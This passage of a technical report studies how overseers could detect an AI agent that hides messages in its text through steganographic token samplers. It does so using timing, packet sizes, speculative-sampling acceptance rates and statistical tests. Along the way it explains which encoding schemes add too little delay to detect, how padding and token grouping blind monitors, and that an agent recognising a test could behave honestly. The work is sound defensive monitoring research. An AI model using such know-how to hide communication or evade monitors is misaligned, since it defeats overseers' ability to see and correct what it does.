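|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Pang and Bai's list scheme | 52.9 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| SparSamp | 54.4 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| Shimmer | 55.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Meteor, sorted | 55.2 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| Discop, unsorted | 60.6 | 137.6 | 163.0 |
| Discop, sorted | 69.5 | 109.3 | 129.6 |

Sorted Discop adds 14 ms on Mistral, 51 ms on Llama 3 and 75 ms on Qwen2. Their vocabularies have about 33,000, 128,000 and 152,000 tokens, so the delay is 0.4 to 0.5 ms per thousand vocabulary tokens on all three. This is close to the steady growth that building a tree should cause. Newer models tend to have large vocabularies, so a scheme of this kind would be easier to detect on them.

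The list scheme was faster than ordinary sampling on every model, even though it does far more work per token. Like Pang and Bai's 2025 scheme, it draws a token for every message that is still possible, but it makes between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰ draws per token (roughly half a million to a million), while the 2025 tests used at most 512.

Pang and Bai estimate that a million draws by the ordinary method could take several seconds to tens of seconds. They instead use the alias method, which Alastair Walker devised in the 1970s. The program first divides the probabilities into equal boxes that hold at most two tokens each.

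Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One box can be all A, another all B, and the last half A and half C. The sampler picks a box at random and, if the box holds two tokens, picks one of them at random. With truly random numbers, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Setting up the boxes takes one pass over the vocabulary, and each draw then needs only one comparison.

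Hiding a message can't in itself make generation faster, so the list scheme must be 2 to 6 ms faster because of differences in the code or the test conditions. Pang and Bai report no spread for their times. Their comparison can rule out a large delay for SparSamp, Shimmer and the list scheme, but it is too imprecise to test for a delay of 0.08 ms. It also suggests that an investigator should look for unusually fast responses as well as unusually slow ones.

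An inside observer might do better by counting the random numbers a sampler uses. The alias method uses two per draw, so the list scheme needs between one and two million for each token, while an ordinary sampler can use just one.

The table also shows that sorting need not be slow. In the 2025 test by Bai and colleagues, sorted Meteor added 95 ms per token on Llama 3 while choosing among only 100 tokens. A year later Pang and Bai, who took part in both studies, measured an added delay of only 0.5 ms with the full vocabulary, presumably because they had improved the program. Published delays for the older schemes therefore reflect particular programs, and a determined sender could write a faster one.

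### Effects on speculative sampling

A replaced sampler might also be detectable on systems that use speculative sampling. If the large model rejected more of the small model's drafts, the system would need more forward passes to produce the same text.

In ordinary speculative sampling, suppose the small model gives a token probability 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.6. The system accepts that draft with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. After a rejection it draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model underrated, which restores the large model's distribution. The overall acceptance rate is

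Σ min(p(w), q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the large and small models' probabilities for token w.

A careless sender could lower this rate a great deal. Suppose the message alone determined the large model's token, and the system accepted a draft only if it matched that token. If both models gave two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, independent choices would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, whereas ordinary speculative sampling would accept every draft. An inside observer could see that each pass produced fewer tokens.

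Most of the research on this problem concerns watermarks, statistical signals that let someone with a key recognise a model's text. As in steganography, pseudorandom numbers from the key guide the choice of tokens. Hu and Huang proved in 2024 that no method can always keep a watermark at full strength and also accept as many drafts as ordinary speculative sampling. They considered a watermark to be at full strength only if the token probabilities for each value of the key exactly matched those of the watermarked large model.

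He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, removed the trade-off by measuring strength differently. Their measure is the average divergence between the token probabilities once the key's numbers are known and the original probabilities. For a watermark that leaves the average distribution unchanged, this equals

H(p) − E[H(p_ζ)],

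where H is entropy, ζ stands for the key's numbers, p_ζ is the distribution once they are known, and E averages over them. Strength is highest when the key leaves no uncertainty about the token.

Earlier methods fell short of that maximum because the system used a truly random number to decide whether to accept a draft. The method of He and colleagues also takes this number from the key, so the key determines every step. They prove that the watermark then reaches full strength while the acceptance rate remains Σ min(p(w), q(w)).

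Their experiments agree with the proof. Ordinary speculative sampling produced 2.099 tokens per round when a 68-million-parameter Llama drafted four tokens at a time for a 7-billion-parameter one. The figure was also 2.099 with the Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson developed at OpenAI, and 2.093 with Google's SynthID. These differences are within the margin of error, so counting accepted drafts would not reveal either watermark.

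Response time would still differ between the samplers, at least with this code. Ordinary speculative sampling took 15.6 ms per token, Gumbel-max took 18.0 ms and SynthID took 41.7 ms. Gumbel-max needs a pseudorandom number for every token in the vocabulary, and the tested version of SynthID adjusts the whole list of probabilities 30 times, which probably explains much of the delay. He and colleagues did not investigate why the times differed even though the acceptance rates did not.

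These results apply only partly to hidden messages. The proof about acceptance should hold for any sampler that preserves the average distribution and uses independent random numbers for drafting, accepting and replacing tokens. SparSamp's message-shifted numbers are also uniform, so a similar design could probably keep the normal acceptance rate. But the receiver of a hidden message has to recover every bit, which would normally mean running both models and reproducing each decision to accept or reject a token. A watermark detector only has to find a faint signal across many tokens, and it can tolerate wrong guesses about which of them came from the small model.

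The sender has another difficulty, because the small model drafts several tokens before the large model checks any of them. In SparSamp, the shift for each token depends on which messages remain possible after the previous token, which in turn depends on the large model's probabilities. The sender would have to guess those probabilities or use a scheme in which later shifts don't depend on earlier results. Either approach might reduce speed or capacity, so the acceptance rate is still worth recording.

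### From seconds to fractions of a millisecond

Newer message-encoding samplers add less time, which makes hidden messages harder to detect by timing. On Wang and colleagues' machine, hiding 128 bits would take about a minute with iMEC and six and a half seconds with sorted Discop, both from 2023. SparSamp, from 2025, would need about 0.17 seconds, almost the same as generating the 21 or so tokens without a hidden message. Decoding time has also fallen, from about three minutes with iMEC to less than a fifth of a second with SparSamp.

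Designers have good reason to keep making their schemes faster, even if they never think about timing as evidence, because speed makes a scheme more practical. A recent scheme can still be slow, as range coding is on Llama 2, but a sender can choose a faster one. Controlling the seed adds no time on the sender's side, and detecting SparSamp's 0.08 ms would require careful averaging over many tokens. Pang and Bai warn that their scheme hides a message only in the content of the text, and that someone monitoring the network could still exploit traffic patterns.

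## What attacks on AI assistants show can be read from traffic and timing

Security researchers have measured AI assistants from outside to find out what an eavesdropper could learn about other people's conversations. Their results show how finely an outsider can measure a running system, although they were not looking for hidden messages. Most of the attacks depend on streaming, in which a service sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model generates it.

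Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words in these messages but not their timing or size. The encrypted data is as long as the original plus a fixed amount, so an eavesdropper can count the letters in each token. In an example from *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the packet for the token "Port" had a length of 95 and the packet for "ug" had a length of 93.

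### Topics from packet sizes and times

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could tell from encrypted traffic alone that a user was asking about one sensitive topic. They tested 28 commercial models on the providers' production services. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

The two Microsoft researchers sent each model 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted message in the replies. They trained three kinds of classifier on this data and tested them on phrasings that were not in the training data.

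The table gives the best scores for five of the models. A score of 100 percent means the classifier ranked every conversation about money laundering above every other conversation. Random guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Model and provider | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Times only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
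| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |

On 17 of the 28 models, the best score was 97 percent or higher. Most of that came from sizes, since times alone scored only 60 to 79 percent on the same models. The scores for times are more relevant to an overseer who can already read the reply, because sizes mostly reveal facts about the text.

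Because a real eavesdropper would have to find a few relevant conversations among many others, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. On 17 models, a classifier set to catch 20 percent of the money laundering conversations would raise no false alarms. On eight of those models, it could catch half of these conversations without false alarms.

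These projections are less certain than they look. When the classifier for OpenAI's o1-mini had to catch half the target conversations, the projected share of correct alarms fell from 100 to 10.5 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce exactly that drop, so the perfect scores probably mean there were no false alarms in a test set of about that size. A test set that small cannot establish a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the figures conservatively, and Microsoft's own announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also calls them projections.

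The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which turned out to be unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The first defence was measured on Microsoft's live service, and the other two were simulated on recorded traffic. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk. Fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic but did little to hide timing. On eight models, the attack's score from timing alone fell by at most 7.7 percentage points, and on Mistral Large it did not fall at all.

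### Counting accepted drafts

Packet sizes can also reveal details of the computation that the text doesn't show. With speculative sampling, a streaming server often sends each round's tokens together, so a larger packet means the large model accepted more of the draft.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They recorded up to 30 replies to each question, trained a classifier on the packet sizes, and tested it on five new replies per question. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

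Wei and colleagues tested four systems, none of them a commercial assistant. Three were research prototypes on laboratory machines, where the classifier identified between 91.6 and 100 percent of the questions at temperature 0.3. The fourth was vLLM, a widely used serving program, running on a rented cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Accuracy there was 77.6 percent at temperature 0.3 and 24 percent at temperature 1.0, where replies to the same question vary more.

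On the remote server, the researchers also compared how well packet sizes and arrival times identified the questions. At temperature 0.3, arrival times alone identified 14.4 percent of them, and 6.4 percent when the researchers simulated a busy server. Packet sizes identified 77.6 percent in both cases, because a busy server delays packets without changing their contents.

The number of rounds is useful to an overseer because it indicates how many times the large model ran. The same paragraph could take 50 rounds or 100, and the text alone does not show which, but an overseer who also sees how the tokens were grouped can estimate the number. This estimate might expose a careless message-encoding sampler that lowers the acceptance rate, but Wei and colleagues did not test one. Their classifier learned patterns that came largely from differences between the answers, and when they reworded the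 questions, its accuracy on the three prototypes fell to between 18.8 and 40 percent.

### Gaps between tokens

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that speculative sampling and similar shortcuts leak information through timing. These methods generate predictable text faster than difficult text, so an eavesdropper who measures the gaps between packets learns something about the content.

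The researchers first attacked open models on their own server, using five shortcuts. The eavesdropper could almost always distinguish a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers. Over a long conversation, the eavesdropper could also distinguish medical questions from programming questions with 89.5 to 99.8 percent accuracy.

Carlini and Nasr then tested production services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions equally fast. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo released over the following winter answered easy questions about 10 percent faster than hard ones, a statistically significant difference, and the April 2024 version answered them twice as fast. On GPT-3.5, the production model that leaked least, 500 training queries were enough to distinguish the two number requests with 94.7 percent accuracy.

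The gaps showed where in a reply the behaviour changed. For one of the number requests, the two researchers found that the service switched at about the 50th token to a pattern of one delayed token followed by two fast ones. An outside observer might notice a regular pattern from a message-encoding sampler in the same way. For example, Fleshman's sender makes a check every 12 tokens, which an observer might notice if the check takes long enough to stand out from the ordinary variation in the gaps.

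Claude 3 Opus at first seemed much harder to attack, with a success rate of only 60 percent. This was because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which misaligned the timing gaps from one run to the next. Each token added about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could count the tokens from the packet's size and correct the timing, which raised the success rate to 100 percent.

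Timing patterns can also go out of date. The researchers trained classifiers on one day and reused them over the next month. The classifiers for the Claude models kept working, those for GPT-4 slowly lost accuracy, and the one for GPT-3.5 suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An investigator's baseline could also become useless, and an unrelated change to the servers could be mistaken for hidden computation.

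### Length from total time

Some services send the whole reply at once, so an observer can measure only its total time and size. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that an observer can still use the time to infer how many tokens the model generated, because each token takes roughly the same time.

On local machines, token count and response time were almost perfectly correlated, with a coefficient of at least 0.987 for all four models tested. For GPT-4o on OpenAI's production service, the correlation was only 0.370, so length accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in response time. Most of the rest seems to have come from the servers, since the time per token could more than double, while network delay varied by about 30 percent.

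The three researchers partly corrected for this by sending their own test requests every minute and using the median of the last five measurements to estimate how busy the service was when the victim's request arrived. With this correction, an eavesdropper could tell which of two labels GPT-4o had given a piece of text 74.7 percent of the time, because the model tended to write longer explanations for one label than for the other. An overseer with only an outside connection could send similar reference requests alongside the suspect ones.

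### From eavesdropping to monitoring

All of these attackers compare inputs that change the visible text, its length or how predictable it is. They use sizes and times as a substitute for reading the text, but an overseer who can read it gains nothing from inferring its topic or length this way. Someone looking for a hidden message has to find a difference between runs whose text has the same distribution. None of the attackers looked for timing differences that remain once the text is known.

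In a closer parallel, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the wait for the first token to find out which of 17 commercial providers were caching prompts. A service that caches prompts stores some of its work on a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same words. This shortens the wait for the first token but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

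Gu and colleagues tested providers for prompt caching by timing responses to prompts of 5,000 random letters. In random order, they took 250 measurements with new prompts and 250 with prompts they had already sent, either in full or with the same beginning. Without caching, the waiting times for the two groups should have the same distribution. They counted a difference as caching only if it would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they detected caching at eight providers. At some of these, individual cached and uncached responses were hard to tell apart, but the difference was clear over 250 pairs.

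This audit shows that an outside observer can detect a change in a production service's computation even when the change does not affect the model's output. But Gu and colleagues had two advantages that an investigator of hidden messages would usually lack. They could trigger the suspected behaviour by repeating a prompt, and the timing difference was large because the server could skip most of the work on a very long prompt.

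The same measurements would mean different things to an eavesdropper and to an overseer who already has the text:

| Measurement | What attackers inferred | What it might add to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a packet with one token | Token length and topic | Nothing |
| Number of tokens sent together | Which question the user asked | How often the large model ran |
| Wait for the first token | Whether the prompt was in a cache | Hidden work before the answer |
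| Gaps between tokens | Topic, language or prompt | Delay from a replaced sampler |
| Total time | Length of the reply | Work that the length does not explain |

The slower message-encoding schemes would cause timing differences as large as those that outside observers have measured. In Pang and Bai's tests, sorted Discop increased the time per token by 26 to 137 percent, more than the 10 percent difference that Carlini and Nasr found on a production service. SparSamp's delay on a model of similar size would be at most one-fiftieth of that difference, and none of these attacks shows that an outside observer could measure it.

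An eavesdropper can also collect labelled examples more easily than an investigator can. Anyone can send a service questions about money laundering and about other topics, and record the traffic for each. An investigator may have no recordings of the suspect system hiding a message. They could build a sampler that encodes messages and train a classifier on recordings of it, but the classifier might not recognise a different encoding scheme.

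However, an overseer can often question the same system many times. In a laboratory test, Carlini and Nasr combined the timing of 100 related requests and identified, without a mistake, which of 1,000 prompts a user had chosen. Repetition would help an overseer find hidden messages only if the agent hid something in enough of its replies.

Traffic may be more useful for noticing that an agent is doing a different job from the one its operator assigned. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only the sizes, directions and times of encrypted packets to identify which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. They could still recognise the tasks from one agent's traffic alone. However, all the agents ran the same small model on the researchers' own server, and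 the classifier chose only among kinds of task it had been trained on.

This kind of monitoring would take a lot of work in a real organisation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on employees' unauthorised use of AI agents, points out that an overseer would need access to the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. Even then, the result would be only a probability and would not identify the program or user responsible.

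### Defences that also blind overseers

Providers have responded to these attacks mostly by disguising packet sizes. In March 2024, Cloudflare began adding a field of random length to each streamed message, after researchers at Ben-Gurion University reconstructed more than a quarter of an assistant's responses from token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or told providers about their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had addressed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other providers declined to act or did not reply. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its Azure service.

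At least five providers also changed their caching policies after Gu and colleagues reported their results, for example by no longer sharing caches between organisations.

These defences are far from universal. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying an assistant and found full protection in only one. Its attack recovered an average of about 70 percent of the information in medical and legal conversations.

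Random padding barely hinders an overseer. It disguises sizes but leaves arrival times unchanged, and the person who receives the reply can decrypt it and discard the padding. OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* also describes a setting that lets customers turn the padding off. Padding mainly affects someone who watches the network but cannot read the text. That observer could not reliably tell how many tokens arrived together, and so could not make the correction that Carlini and Nasr needed for Claude.

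Sending tokens in groups is worse for an overseer, because the recipient cannot recover the time of each token. A long reply still reveals the average time per token, so a slow sampler would look slow. But if a service sent 12 tokens at a time, a delay at every twelfth token would occur once in every group and leave no pattern. Grouping can also fail to protect users fully. When Wei and colleagues combined the tokens from 20 rounds of speculative sampling, their attack still identified 52 percent of the questions on one system, down from 100 percent.

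Deliberate delay can remove all timing evidence. Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. An interval of 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50 to 300 percent. At 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic falls below 10 percent, and tokens arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average.

An 80-millisecond interval would also hide many message-encoding samplers. At the speeds Pang and Bai measured on Mistral, ordinary sampling and sorted Discop would both normally have a token ready in time, so the recipient would see the same steady stream. On Qwen2, sorted Discop took well over 80 milliseconds per token, so many messages would be empty and the recipient could notice.

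*Mirage* (2026) describes a more selective defence that hides from users whether a prompt was in a cache. The server holds back the first token until a fixed time has passed, long enough for about 97 percent of uncached requests to finish. Cached and uncached requests then appear to take equally long. The wait would also conceal any hidden work that finished before the deadline. The server delays the rest of the reply by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens do not change and could still reveal a slow sampler.

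The provider can avoid most of this conflict by recording internally when the sampler chooses each token, before the server adds padding, groups tokens or delays them. This gives the overseer precise measurements without weakening users' protection against eavesdroppers.

Outside auditors would need the provider to share those records. The provider could include the server's own timings in the encrypted reply, where the customer could read them but an eavesdropper could not. Gu and colleagues found such timings at more than half of the services they tested, often in undocumented fields. But in the caching attack, the attacker is a customer who uses response times to learn about other customers' prompts. Exact server timings would make this easier unless each customer had a separate cache.

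## Testing for extra time against a baseline

An investigator can measure a delay of a fraction of a millisecond per token by averaging over enough tokens. But response times also vary when there is no hidden work, often by more than that. The investigator has to show that the extra time comes from hidden work and not from a busier server, a different setting or a longer text.

### Choosing a test and collecting honest runs

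The investigator should first write down which kind of hidden work they suspect and what trace it should leave, such as longer gaps between tokens if the sampler was replaced. They should also choose the measurement and the alarm threshold before looking at any suspect data. Someone who tries 20 independent measurements, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

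Next, they time the same system doing work they know involves no hidden computation, for instance with a sampler whose code they have inspected. The model, hardware, sampling settings and load should match those of the suspect runs.

Two servers started with the same command can still have different settings. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, compared two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, using the same model and type of GPU. Under default settings, vLLM took up to 64 times as long as SGLang to return the first token. Much of the difference came from whether the server split long prompts into chunks. In the versions tested, vLLM decided this from the maximum text length and SGLang from the GPU's memory. Matching this setting removed 78 percent of the difference in capacity at the load where that difference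 was largest. An investigator should therefore compare the settings that each server logs at startup.

Honest runs from one provider are also a poor baseline for another, even when both offer the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026) estimated in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that choosing among providers would raise the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90 percent over the official service.

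### Removing the time that the text explains

By the chain rule, a time difference counts as evidence only if it remains when the text is the same. The most direct way to hold the text fixed is to replay the suspect's reply on the honest system. For each token, the honest sampler does its usual work, and the server then replaces the sampled token with the corresponding one from the reply. Both runs then have the same length and the same context at every step.

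If replay is impossible, the investigator can predict how long honest work should take and test what is left over. Datta, Khare and colleagues (2026), in *VelServe*, use a suitable model to schedule work on a server. A server usually handles many requests together as a batch, and each step produces one token for every active request. They model the time for a step as

t = a + c₁p + c₂b + g Σ Cᵢkᵢ + ε.

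Here a is a fixed time per step, p is the number of prompt tokens the step processes, and b is the number of requests receiving a new token. The sum covers the time added by context, where each chunk of Cᵢ tokens starts kᵢ tokens into its text. The residual ε covers everything else, including occasional stalls in the host computer.

An inside observer could estimate the constants from honest runs, subtract the predicted times from the suspect's times and test the residuals. An outside observer usually can't, because p and b depend on other users' requests.

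The correction must leave out anything the hidden work would change. For example, an agent that secretly generates many drafts increases the number of requests in the batch, so correcting for batch size would remove the delay the investigator is looking for. Correcting for rejected draft tokens in speculative sampling could also hide a sampler that causes more rejections.

### How many tokens the test needs

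Suppose for now that the investigator knows the honest mean exactly. Let s be the standard deviation of the corrected time per token and d the average delay that hidden work adds. If the noise is independent from one token to the next, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of s/√n.

The alarm goes off when this average exceeds the honest mean by more than z_a × s/√n. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent requires z_a = 2.33, since a normally distributed quantity lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1 percent of the time. To miss hidden work only 1 percent of the time, the delay d must lie another z_b = 2.33 standard deviations above the threshold. This gives d = (z_a + z_b)s/√n, and therefore

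n = ((z_a + z_b)s / d)²,

where z_a + z_b is 4.65 before rounding.

If we assume, for illustration, independent noise of 5 ms per token, detecting SparSamp's delay of 0.08 ms requires (4.65 × 5/0.08)², or about 85,000 tokens, which is 170 replies of 500 tokens. Detecting the 9.8 ms that unsorted Discop added on the same machine requires only about 6 tokens, although a real test should use more because an average over so few tokens may not be normally distributed.

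Comparing averages can also miss a delay that affects only some tokens. If a sampler pauses at every twelfth token, the mean gap between tokens grows by only a twelfth of the pause, while the slowest 8 percent or so of gaps may grow by nearly all of it. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) describe a test for timing leaks in software in *SILENT*. The test compares several quantiles of the two sets of times, such as the fastest 10 percent and the slowest 10 percent, and does not assume that the noise is normal.

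After a positive result, the investigator needs to repeat the test on fresh data with the same measurement, correction and threshold, because the original test may have been fitted to a peculiarity of the first set of runs.

### Estimated baselines and correlated delays

In practice, the investigator must also estimate the honest mean. With n suspect tokens and m honest tokens, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of s√(1/n + 1/m). If the two samples are equally large, each must have about 170,000 tokens to detect a 0.08 ms delay with the same error rates. With fewer than about 85,000 honest tokens, no number of suspect tokens would be enough.

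The noise s is also an estimate, usually from a short trial. Dunsche and colleagues used 300 trial measurements to predict how many they would need to find a known leak of about 20 processor cycles in Kyber, an encryption method. They predicted that 785 measurements would give a 90 percent chance of detection, but with that many they detected the leak only 69 percent of the time. They recommend collecting somewhat more data than the calculated amount.

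Correlated delays can raise the number of tokens needed much further. One slow step delays every request in the batch, and Datta and colleagues found that stalls come in bursts. Tokens in the same reply may also share a delay because they were generated on the same machine under the same load. If replies have 500 tokens and the times for any two tokens in a reply have a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. Finding a 0.08 ms delay against a known baseline would then take about 500,000 tokens.

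Ignoring this correlation would raise the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 17 percent, because the true standard deviation of the average would be 2.4 times the calculated one. A similar false alarm seems to have occurred with mbedTLS, a widely used encryption library. An earlier test indicated a timing leak, but researchers could not find one in the code. Dunsche and colleagues found strong correlation between successive measurements and detected no leak with their own test. They estimated that reliably detecting a leak of the reported size would take about 13.4 million measurements.

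The test handles correlation by resampling blocks of consecutive measurements, which preserves the correlation within each block. For language models, a simple alternative is to treat a whole reply, or a whole session on one server, as a single observation.

### Drift in the baseline

Timing more tokens reduces random noise but not systematic differences between the suspect and honest runs, such as those caused by load, batching, caching or hardware. Suppose these can shift the honest mean by 0.1 ms between the two sets of runs. Timing a million tokens might give a very precise measurement of a 0.08 ms difference, but an honest system could have produced the same difference, so it wouldn't be convincing evidence of hidden computation at any sample size.

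Dunsche and colleagues allow for this by choosing a tolerance, Δ, and raising the alarm only for differences larger than Δ. In the simple test above, the number of tokens becomes

n = ((z_a + z_b)s / (d − Δ))²,

which applies only when d is greater than Δ. With a tolerance of 0.1 ms, a difference of 0.2 ms needs 54,000 tokens instead of 13,500. If drift could also make the suspect runs 0.1 ms faster, only hidden delays above 0.2 ms would be sure to show up eventually.

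They ran into this limit when timing a web server that responded more slowly to known usernames than to unknown ones. From another continent, they estimated the leak at 45 microseconds and the bias in their measurements at 53 microseconds, so the calculation gave no usable sample size.

Recent measurements suggest that a drift of 0.1 ms is realistic even on a private machine. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) started the same vLLM server three times for each of many configurations. *Capacity Planning for Resource-Constrained Clinical LLM Serving* (2026) also contains repeated measurements of a private system. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent commercial services the same question every hour for five days, with a limit of 512 output tokens. The table gives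 the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| System | Measurement | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM on desktop machines (Bhimani and colleagues) | Gap between tokens after restarting | 0.4% typically, 10.4% at most |
| Private clinical system (*Capacity Planning*) | Mean response time | 0.3–0.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro service (Bian and colleagues) | Total response time | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o service (Bian and colleagues) | Total response time | 36.8% |
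| Llama 3.1 70B service (Bian and colleagues) | Total response time | 135% |

On a server with a 28 ms gap between tokens, 0.4 percent is 0.11 ms, which is more than SparSamp's delay. In seven configurations, restarting the server made a much larger difference, with two launches agreeing within 0.4 percent and the third differing in speed by 9 to 19 percent. Bhimani and colleagues did not establish why. In two of these cases, the server logged the same choice of GPU programs for every launch.

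Load can change times far more than a restart does. With Llama 3.1 8B on one of these machines, the gap grew from 72 ms for a single request to 521 ms when the server handled 64 at once. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that load on shared services follows the working day and week. An honest run at night is therefore a poor baseline for a suspect run in the afternoon. Old baselines are also risky, since Carlini and Nasr saw one become useless within about a month.

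Small differences in speed become especially misleading when a server is near its maximum load. In one of Anwar and Keshvadi's tests, two programs differed by only 4.6 percent in the number of requests they completed, but users of the slower one typically waited 12.3 times as long for the first token. The slower program could not quite keep up with incoming requests, so a queue formed and grew for as long as the test ran. A slightly slow sampler could cause the same delay, but so could any other small slowdown. The gaps between tokens at low load are easier to interpret.

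An outside observer faces much more noise. In a separate three-day test by Bian and colleagues, GPT-4o took 9.39 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percent. SparSamp would add about 41 ms to a 512-token reply, so detecting it would take about 77,000 replies even with a perfectly known baseline. OpenAI's more expensive priority service was faster and steadier, which would reduce the number of replies needed to about 8,400. Both figures are optimistic because they are based on treating all the variation as independent noise, and some of it is probably drift.

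Unusual timing does not show what caused it. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten services that resell access to AI models. On the service with the least steady response times, a classifier attributed only 47 percent of the supposed GPT-4o replies to GPT-4o. On another service, whose response times were also much less steady than OpenAI's own, it attributed 93 percent. Unsteady timing therefore did not reliably indicate a substituted model, and Lin and colleagues treat timing only as supporting evidence.

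### Interleaving suspect and honest runs

The best protection against drift is to interleave suspect and honest runs in random order. A server slowdown then affects both kinds of run and largely cancels when the investigator compares them.

Suppose a server's time per token rises steadily by 0.1 ms over an hour. Running the honest system for the first half hour and the suspect system for the second would create a false difference of 0.05 ms. Alternating between them every minute would reduce this to less than 0.002 ms. A random order also protects against regular disturbances. If a maintenance program ran every two minutes, for example, with strict alternation it might always run during the suspect system's turn.

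In *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, Abedi and Brecht (2017) used recorded measurements from Amazon's cloud to show that common methods could report a 38 percent difference between two identical systems at a 95 percent confidence level. Random interleaving allowed fair comparisons on the same data. In their eavesdropping tests, Microsoft's researchers similarly shuffled questions about money laundering among unrelated ones before sending them.

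Each pair of runs should also use the same machine. *ElastiBench* (2024) describes running two versions of a program on the same virtual machine and using only their relative difference. The method in *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) also runs both programs at the same time, so that the same interference affects both. This made comparisons 2.3 to 82 times as accurate.

Running suspect and honest requests at the same time on a language-model server could hide the extra time that hidden work takes. If the requests are in the same batch and the server waits for every sampler before starting the next step, a slow sampler delays both kinds equally. The investigator should put the two kinds in separate batches and switch between them often.

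Changing the sampler sometimes requires restarting the server, and each restart adds a new random timing offset. If these offsets have a standard deviation of 0.11 ms, as in the example above, detecting a 0.08 ms delay takes about 82 pairs of launches, however many tokens each launch produces. One launch that was 9 percent slow would shift its group's average by 0.03 ms, more than a third of the delay. Comparing medians would reduce the influence of such launches.

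Interleaving is impossible when the investigator has only old logs, because nobody can recreate the exact load from when they were recorded. It also fails when no trusted version of the system exists, or when an agent hides messages only in situations the investigator cannot reproduce. An agent that recognises a test could behave honestly throughout it.

An investigator can then at least estimate the drift from a system that was not changed. Anwar and Keshvadi changed vLLM's settings but not SGLang's, and measured SGLang again on a cluster they had rebuilt days later. SGLang's response times differed from the earlier ones by 0.5 to 11.7 percent. An investigator with similar records could use the largest change in an unaltered system as the tolerance Δ, although the suspect system might have drifted more.

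### False alarms among many sessions

A test that works well on one suspected session can be nearly useless for screening all sessions. Suppose an overseer tests one million sessions, of which ten contain hidden messages. The test detects 99 percent of the sessions with hidden messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sessions without them. It would flag about ten sessions correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

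| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With hidden messages | 10 | 9.9 |
| Honest | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. If the overseer repeated the test on fresh data from every session that raised an alarm, about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones would remain. A third round would leave about one false alarm. Repeating the test works this well only if the errors are independent from round to round. A session on a slow machine, for example, could raise a false alarm in all three rounds.

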